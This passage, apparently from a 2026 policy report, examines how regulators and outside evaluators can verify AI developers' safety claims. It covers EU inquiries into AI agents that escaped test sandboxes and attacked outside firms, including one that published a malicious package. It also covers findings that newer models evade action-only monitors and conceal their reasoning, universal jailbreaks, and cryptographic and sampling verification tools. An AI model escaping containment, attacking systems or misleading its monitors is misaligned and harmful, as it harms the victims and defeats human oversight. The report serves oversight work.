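- Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the work.
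- Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider for breaking the rules, and also for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, or 3 percent of that turnover, for misleading the Commission.

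The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, so the company can't learn which weaknesses they looked for. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. METR has less access than this even at Anthropic, which does not show it model architectures and has no legal duty to keep working with it.

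The European Commission may struggle to find experts who are both knowledgeable and independent. Before appointing one, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts already advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission lists Miles Brundage and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, among the panel's members. Before appointing METR staff to evaluate Claude, the Commission would have to decide whether METR's access agreement with Anthropic makes them too close to the company.

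These powers depend on the company wanting to sell in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. China has even less influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither offers its services there.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

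In October the EU AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic became public. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

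KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on November 24. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. Two days later, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

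The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission learned more than the companies had already disclosed. It has a better chance of getting new information than the 20 House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman, because it can fine a company for an incomplete answer.

#### Does the exemption for research cover internal tests?

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. The Act's text, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, as well as models built and used only for scientific research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during tests, so on this argument the Act excludes the work the companies were doing. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, because it says the exclusion is meant to protect innovation and the freedom of science.

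A Commission official has answered that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is a sensible aim for a safety law, but the exclusion, as worded, depends on whether a model is on the market or in service, and does not mention escapes. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. That may not help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such a test as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

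The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a more promising approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company that sells a model in the EU could therefore have to answer for how it tested that model. The duty is much harder to apply to a model that the company never sells, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

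Pistillo, of Apollo Research, also examines whether the Act covers unreleased models that a company uses for its own work. He calls the question open but argues that the Act plausibly does cover them, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On his reading, a developer could experiment freely until it gave the model to its staff, and the Act would then apply unless the staff used the model only for scientific research. The phrase "in the Union" also makes it unclear whether the Act covers a model that only employees in California use.

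OpenAI could also object that the Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026, when the duties on providers already applied but the Commission could not yet fine them. If the companies win on the research exemption, the regulator with the strongest right of access will not be able to use it for the stage of development at which these accidents happened.

### What has the UK institute found?

The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to do anything, but developers voluntarily give it early access to their models. The institute has tested more American models than any other foreign body has publicly reported testing. It had already tested Mythos while the Commission was still negotiating over the model.

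In one of those tests, Mythos attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. But a regulator could still use the result to judge how urgently its country's hospitals or banks need to fix their systems. The regulator could not have run the test itself, because Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected partners.

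The institute also tests safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. Finding one that worked for biological misuse took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report did not name the two models, so a foreign regulator could not tell which company had the weaker protection.

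*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published in December 2026, is relevant to the monitoring that companies describe to regulators. It reports that recent frontier models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. The institute also told models to break out of deliberately weak simulated sandboxes. When a monitor could see only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones.

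The models in the sandbox tests were following instructions, so the results show what they can do, not how often they would try it. The results still cast doubt on one of the claims that Apollo is examining at OpenAI, that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers. The institute says that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. A regulator could ask every developer whether its monitors read the reasoning or only the actions, and how often they miss an attack when the reasoning is unavailable.

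### Do other countries believe tests of a rival's models?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models as well as American ones. In September 2025 it published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

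| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent, American models with 8 percent |
| Malicious instructions hidden in an agent's task | Agents using that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them |
| False or misleading Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Cost of similar performance | GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 |

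The politics around the report made it easy to dismiss. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A government that wants its companies to win customers from DeepSeek has an obvious reason to publish such findings. CAISI also used a well-known jailbreak that American developers had had time to defend against, and the British institute's results show that a determined tester can get past American safeguards as well.

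But others can check CAISI's finding about jailbreaks for themselves. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a laboratory in Brazil or India can download the same model and attack it. Two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek acknowledged in a paper in *Nature* that its R1 model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, although it rated the model's built-in safety as comparable to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly about how bad the problem is and which American model makes a fair comparison.

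An estimate of how far a country lags depends more on the tester's choices. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months. Another laboratory would need the same benchmarks to reproduce that number, but CAISI keeps some of them private so that developers can't train on them.

Joint tests by several countries would probably convince more people. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one of Meta's Llama models together in 2024 and found that small differences in method changed the scores. The network behind that exercise does not include China. If Singapore and China jointly tested one American and one Chinese model and published their method, the United States and China would each find the results harder to dismiss than anything CAISI or a Chinese laboratory could publish alone.

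### How do nuclear inspectors use intelligence?

An intelligence service might learn of a secret training run, a theft of model weights or a safety warning that managers ignored, but it rarely shows its evidence. The American agencies' advisory on distillation, for instance, included nothing that outsiders could check. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Countries declare their material and facilities. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find on site, put seals on containers, install cameras and take samples. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program that inspections of its declared sites had missed. The agency has since relied much more on other evidence, including scientific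 papers, trade data, news reports, commercial satellite images and information from member states, some of it from their intelligence services.

#### Iran, 2002 and 2003

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and it wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. In December a research institute in Washington published satellite images and concluded that Natanz was probably meant for enriching uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

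The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz in February 2003. In a pilot plant there, Iran had installed about 100 of roughly 1,000 planned centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It was also building halls for more than 50,000. The visit confirmed the allegation about the site, but it did not show that Iran had broken its agreement with the agency, because the rules Iran had accepted did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

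Some of the evidence of a violation came from a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran said it had only made centrifuge parts there, and at first refused to let inspectors take samples. By the time it agreed in August, it had renovated the building, but the inspectors' swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium it had not declared.

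Some of the particles the inspectors found were highly enriched, which could have pointed to work on a bomb, but Iran said they came from contaminated parts bought abroad. The inspectors kept an open mind, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the agency centrifuge parts for comparison. The results largely supported Iran's explanation. An opposition group's tip had led the agency to find that Iran had hidden nuclear work, and Pakistan's cooperation kept it from overstating that finding.

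One accurate tip doesn't make the next one reliable. In 2015 the same opposition group announced another secret site near Tehran. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues traced the group's photograph of a supposed vault door to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes.

#### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The American government claimed that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons program. As evidence, it cited high-strength aluminum tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and an attempt to buy uranium from Niger. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with authority from the UN Security Council to go anywhere, and by early March they had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites.

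Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The inspectors asked for records that should exist if this was true, and received designs, purchase records and committee minutes. These fit the explanation, and the inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for anything else. The documents about Niger, which the United States handed over in February, were forgeries. Inspectors compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found obvious mistakes, such as a letter dated 2000 in the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

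ElBaradei told the Security Council on March 7, 2003, that the agency had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The inspectors had no power to make governments act on what they found, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The inspectors, with a tiny fraction of the American intelligence budget, had been right because they could visit the sites and ask for the paperwork.

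#### Would the method work for AI?

A regulator with the Commission's powers could treat intelligence the same way. If a foreign intelligence service reported that a developer had run agents overnight without a monitor, the Commission could demand the monitor's logs, the staff rota and the messages about any alerts. To hide the lapse, the company would have to forge a consistent set of these records, most of which it would already have if the monitor had been running.

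AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because a developer can delete a log and leave little trace, while uranium particles survived the renovation at Kalaye Electric. It therefore matters more that inspectors act quickly and that rules require developers to keep records. There is also no international inspectorate for AI, and proposals to use special hardware to check agreements between states are still mostly research.

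### Why might governments keep information to themselves?

Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient neither passes it on nor reveals where it came from. Those conditions make the information awkward to use in a case against a company. Under the Commission's regulation, a company that faces a fine can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, apart from confidential passages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see much more of the file, unredacted, although the Commission may withhold documents in exceptional cases. A foreign service would not want its source's report in that file. It would be more willing to tell the Commission which records to request from the company, so that the Commission could use those as evidence instead.

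Similar limits apply to sharing company secrets across borders. The Commission may not disclose business secrets from its proceedings, and the AI Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have agreed to protect it. If California's attorney general wanted OpenAI's November replies to the Commission, it would be simplest to demand copies from OpenAI. Because of these limits, a state and the EU could each hold part of the evidence about the same breach without knowing it.

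Governments also want their own companies to succeed. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States. The American government has useful information about both companies because it can access their models before release, but it might not share that information with a regulator it regards as hostile. Export controls like those it used against Anthropic in June could also stop a foreign institute from getting access to models for testing at all.

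The EU has an economic interest, since European developers would gain if regulators slowed their American competitors. The Commission can more easily defend a fine as a safety measure if it publishes enough evidence for people in other countries to check its claims. Its case against OpenAI would rest on OpenAI's own logs, which METR and Redwood Research have already partly examined, so American officials could compare the Commission's account with sources they have more reason to trust.

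## How can a claim be checked without exposing secrets?

The evidence that could settle a dispute about an AI company often contains information that few people should see. An agent's log may include customers' conversations, details of how the company trains its models, or working instructions for a cyberattack. Handing over the log may harm the company's customers or help its competitors, but if the company refuses, outsiders have to take its word. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the questions in a safety test can train its next model on them, and a good score would then be weak evidence that the model is safe.

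Suppose a developer claims that the model it tested is the model it deployed, and that the model's logs contain no undisclosed serious incident. Checking the first part requires showing that two sets of files match. The second part is harder to check because it requires showing that something is absent from a very large number of records. Several tools can check parts of this claim while revealing little else.

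### Fingerprints of models and logs

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later, or never. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The company could use it in three steps:

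1. On the day of the safety test, it publishes the fingerprint of the model's files.
2. It keeps the files themselves secret, since nobody can reconstruct them from the fingerprint.
3. Later, an inspector computes the fingerprint of the deployed model's files at the company's offices and compares it with the published one.

If the two fingerprints match, the files are identical, and the inspector never needs to take a copy away. Short or predictable contents can be guessed, however. If a company committed to the single word "yes" or "no", anyone could compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one it had published. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and reveals that number when it opens the commitment.

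A useful commitment would cover the model's filters, standing instructions and tool permissions as well as its weights. Otherwise the company could run the tested weights with weaker filters or different instructions, and the model would behave differently even though the weights' fingerprint matched. The company would also have to test the version it serves, because developers often compress a model before release, which changes the fingerprint even if the behavior hardly changes.

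A company can compute a fingerprint for each record in a log, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To reveal one record out of a million, it shows that record and about 20 of the intermediate fingerprints. Anyone can then confirm that the record belongs to the log without seeing the others. If the company publishes a new fingerprint every night, it can't rewrite or delete an old entry without creating a mismatch.

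A commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed since the company made the commitment. If OpenAI had committed to its logs, the disguised commands that METR found in them would have been preserved, but nothing in the commitment would have shown that they were disguised.

### Which model is the server running?

An inspector who examines files on a disk still doesn't know which files the company's servers use to answer customers. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

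- The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
- As the computer starts, it takes the fingerprint of each layer of software before running it.
- The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report that includes both this number and the fingerprints. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report.
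- The outsider compares the fingerprints with those of software that they, or someone they trust, have already examined.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so even the data center's owner can't read it. Engineers call the protected area a secure enclave.

The attested program could support the claim about the deployed model by taking the fingerprint of the weights as it loads them and adding it to the report. If the servers that answer customers reported the same fingerprint that the company published on the day of the test, outsiders would have strong evidence that the deployed model was the one tested. They would still have to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys secret and the hardware to resist tampering.

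The hardware has a worrying security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the protections of leading companies, and an AI developer that wanted to cheat might have the machines in its own building. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

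### A test of Gemini with hidden questions

In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a pilot that used confidential computing to hide an evaluator's questions from Google and Google's model from the evaluator. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage. Trask and his coauthors, most of whom work for Google or the software's maker, OpenMined, believe it was the first such test to protect both a company's advanced model and another organization's private questions. Anthropic and the British institute had tried the approach in 2024, but only with public material: GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and five questions from an existing dataset.

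Google loaded the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on Google Cloud that used an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI supplied encrypted prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which tried to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI then decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

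Each side's software could also contain secrets. In principle, both sides read all the code before approving it, but Google doesn't want outsiders to read the code that runs Gemini. The method lets a company hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI could then be confident that the hidden code would not copy its prompts.

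The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini uses proprietary components, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI accepted this limitation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

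Google's several roles matter because an enclave is designed to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, and here the cloud provider was also the company that was not supposed to see the questions. In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The limitations in the technical report support a weaker conclusion. The pilot protected well against prompts leaking into Google's training data by accident, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to abuse the uninspected code or its control of the verification. A regulator could rent the enclave from another cloud company and have a third party verify the report, though Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

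The report puts the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, but this figure comes from Nvidia, and the partners did not measure it in the pilot. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. Standard contracts would help, especially from January 2028, when Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. Larger models would need many connected enclaves, which the partners have not yet tried.

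The public learned nothing about Gemini's safety from AVERI's test. MINT, a research group that follows AI oversight, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, published no score and took no payment. The pilot also was not designed to prove that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. Evaluators could add that check by comparing the models' fingerprints.

### Proof without trusted hardware

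A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a color-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colors, without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped, and the two of you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly every time would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend knows that the colors differ but has learned nothing else about them.

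Cryptographers can build similar proofs for computer programs. A developer could commit to the tested model's weights and then prove that those weights produced a particular answer, without revealing them. Unlike attestation, this requires no trust in a chip manufacturer. But the proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A developer could not produce a proof for every answer, but if the method worked for larger models, an inspector could ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random.

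A developer could also prove that a certain program had searched every record in a committed log and found no serious incident. But the program could miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read its models' reasoning, on Claude's break-ins at three outside companies. The monitors would have missed the break-in in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as simulated. A valid proof that this monitor had found nothing in the log would not have shown a regulator that no serious incident had occurred.

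### How many records must an inspector read?

An inspector can instead read a random sample, which exposes a few hundred records rather than millions. The company first commits to the complete log. The inspector then picks records using random numbers that the company could not predict, and the company opens those records in a secure room. If the company knew which records would be picked, it could alter them before committing to the log.

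If a fraction f of records contain a violation, each random draw has a probability of 1 − f of missing them. An inspector who makes n independent draws therefore finds at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1 percent of records contain a violation, 300 draws give about a 95 percent chance of finding one. If only 0.1 percent do, 300 draws give a 26 percent chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

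Serious incidents can be much rarer than that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude's break-ins involved only six. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12 percent chance of including any of the six. For a 95 percent chance, an inspector would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total.

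Automated searches can cover far more records, and sampling can then test the search. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. An inspector could check a random sample of 3,000 from the roughly 472 million that the first scan excluded. If all were clean, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.1 percent of the excluded transcripts contained a violation, but that could still mean up to about 472,000 transcripts. Planting fake incidents in the logs would be a better test, because the inspector could use the share that the search found to estimate what share of real incidents it was likely to miss.

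Sampling is better suited to detecting common failures than rare ones. An inspector can learn a lot from a sample of 300 alerts about whether staff usually investigate them on time, but can't use that sample to rule out a single disaster.

### What if the company leaves records out?

This arithmetic assumes that the inspector samples from the complete set of records. If the company has removed every incriminating record, the inspector will find none even by reading everything that remains.

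A company can overlook records without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which an auditor would not have found even by reading all of the original 141,006 runs.

Regular commitments make it much harder to remove records later. Each new entry can include the fingerprint of the one before it, so a deleted entry leaves a visible break in the chain. This doesn't address runs the company never recorded. To prevent those, the company could use attested software that starts an agent only after creating a log entry. An unrecorded agent would then have to run on chips outside that system.

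Tracking computing power can reveal undisclosed runs, because every run uses some. Suppose a data center has 10,000 AI chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's records account for 6.8 million and repairs and idle time for another 200,000, then 200,000 chip-hours are missing, equal to about 278 chips running all month. The company would have to explain how those hours were used.

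A dishonest company could hide work by exaggerating how much computing its declared work used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests two checks. Inspectors could rerun random segments of the declared work on a computer they trust and see whether the results roughly match. They could also attach sensors to the chips, since hidden work would make the declared work appear to run too slowly, use too much electricity, or draw power in an unexpected pattern. Neither check is yet reliable against a determined cheat, who might be able to fabricate records that pass a partial rerun.

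The measurements are also imprecise. If the sensors in the example were accurate to within 5 percent, the margin of error would be 360,000 chip-hours, and the missing 200,000 could be measurement error. Compute accounting could therefore expose a large secret training run, but not one unrecorded agent. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent and 10 to 34 hours of active work. To find an omission that small, an inspector would do better to compare the company's records with someone else's, such as a cloud provider's network logs or those of a victim like Hugging Face.

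### Agreements between countries

Much of the research on these tools is about how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, as inspectors do for nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one of two especially thorough reports from 2025, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into four parts: checking that a state has described its declared computing work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist.

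A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest part. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of detecting a false description but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the state would hide a data center. The report therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to cover all four parts by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
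|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Early versions exist | Attackers can probably defeat current chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs development | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signs | Needs development | Imprecise; small projects can escape notice |
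| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations to inspectors | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people also protect the technical ones, because tampering with the chips requires people, who might talk about it. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering.

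*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes more pessimistic assumptions. It assumes, for example, that developers can spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. Even so, it concludes that with about five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on what data centers compute, though they can't today. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. A system for detecting AI emergencies might become verifiable in five years, but detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to check. The two reports broadly agree, but they are not entirely independent, since Brundage contributed to both.

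Harack and colleagues propose putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar but smaller arrangement in which the inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected party would guard the room and control what left it. If only pass or fail results could leave, a thousand tests would release at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle out a useful part of it this way.

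A regulator could build such a room for a domestic company more easily than two rival states could agree on one. It can order the company to keep logs and let inspectors in, and it can punish the company for lying. It may also be able to get usage records from the cloud provider that rents the company its chips.

### Which tools can outsiders use now?

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | Use for academics and newsrooms |
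|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Ready; free software runs on any laptop | Both can use them without a company's help |
| Random sampling | Ready | Both can sample public records; internal ones require access |
| Confidential computing | Worked for one small commercial model; needs development for the largest | Academics with private tests, if the company cooperates |
| Attestation of deployed models | Technology exists; needs more secure hardware | Both could check the reports if companies published them |
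| Zero-knowledge proofs | Practical for small models; too slow for frontier ones | Academics can develop them; either could check a finished proof |
| Compute accounting | Rough totals possible; precise methods need development | Both can use rough estimates of capacity from satellite images |

A newsroom could use a commitment to protect a leaked document. A reporter who receives a safety memo could publish its fingerprint the same day, without the memo. If a regulator later obtains the company's original and its fingerprint matches, the regulator knows that the reporter had a genuine copy, without the reporter having to hand it over. However, some companies give each employee a slightly different version of a sensitive document to trace leaks. Such a company could compute the fingerprint of every version and identify the source. The random number described earlier prevents this as long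 as the reporter keeps it secret, but the regulator needs that number to make the comparison.

Academics can sometimes study private records without reading them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic used an automated tool to analyze about 250,000 Claude conversations for researchers at Stanford, about the same number for researchers at Oxford, and a similar number of coding sessions for METR. Anthropic's staff checked every result before sharing it. The samples came from individual users' accounts and excluded business customers. The researchers could also have confirmed that Anthropic had not picked a favorable sample if it had first published a cryptographic commitment, which would fix the set of eligible conversations without revealing them, and then drawn the sample using random numbers the researchers supplied.

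## How much verification capacity would be needed?

Reading logs, running tests and interviewing staff all take people, and those people need other resources to do the work. Verification capacity has five parts:

- skilled people, who can tell a serious problem from a harmless one;
- money to pay them and cover their costs;
- access to the models, records and staff they have to examine;
- computing power to run tests and search records;
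- time to finish before the company or the regulator makes a decision.

The number of assessments an evaluator can do depends on whichever is scarcest: staff, money, computing power, access to companies or time. An evaluator with enough staff for ten assessments, money for twenty and computing power for eight can do only two if only two companies grant it access. More money can buy computing power and, more slowly, attract staff, but it can't secure access to a company that refuses or add a month before a launch.

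The UK AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. More experts would not have helped. Apollo Research could have a similar problem at OpenAI, where it has staff and four months to work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

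### How large are the evaluators?

Most outside verifiers are small. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each. The table's figures for public bodies are older than the rest and give only a rough idea of their present size.

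| Organization | Type | Staff or money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit evaluator | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in commitments over six months | August–October 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Private evaluator | Six people assigned to OpenAI for four months | November 2026 |
| AVERI | Nonprofit evaluator | About $7.5 million raised toward a goal of $13 million | January 2026 |
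| Vals AI | Commercial evaluator | About 30 staff, up from eight; $40 million funding round | August–October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public body | £100 million in initial funding | 2023 |
| US CAISI | Public body | $10 million for its predecessor | 2024 |
| EU AI Office | Public body | More than 125 staff for all its duties, not only model safety | 2025 |
| Leading AI companies | Companies under examination | Thousands of staff; $19 billion to $100 billion each in capital spending | July 2025–October 2026 |

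METR has grown quickly. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. That October, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic funders. The $71 million METR raised in six months of 2026 is about five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. But the lowest capital spending in the table, $19 billion, is nearly 270 times that $71 million.

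From March to early November 2026, METR listed eight reviews and tests that each dealt with a single developer, six on Anthropic and two on OpenAI. In remarks quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to carry out all the evaluations that companies and governments request while also building new tests and reading developers' safety claims.

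### What do other industries suggest?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI and how many people governments would need. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial products, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defense contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

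For each regime, the researchers recorded who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They rated each regime's industry as high, medium or low on several factors, using rough substitutes where they had no direct measure. For example, they judged how uncertain an industry's risks were partly by how many of its technical standards were still under development. Four of the factors make up what the paper calls criticality: how badly outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.

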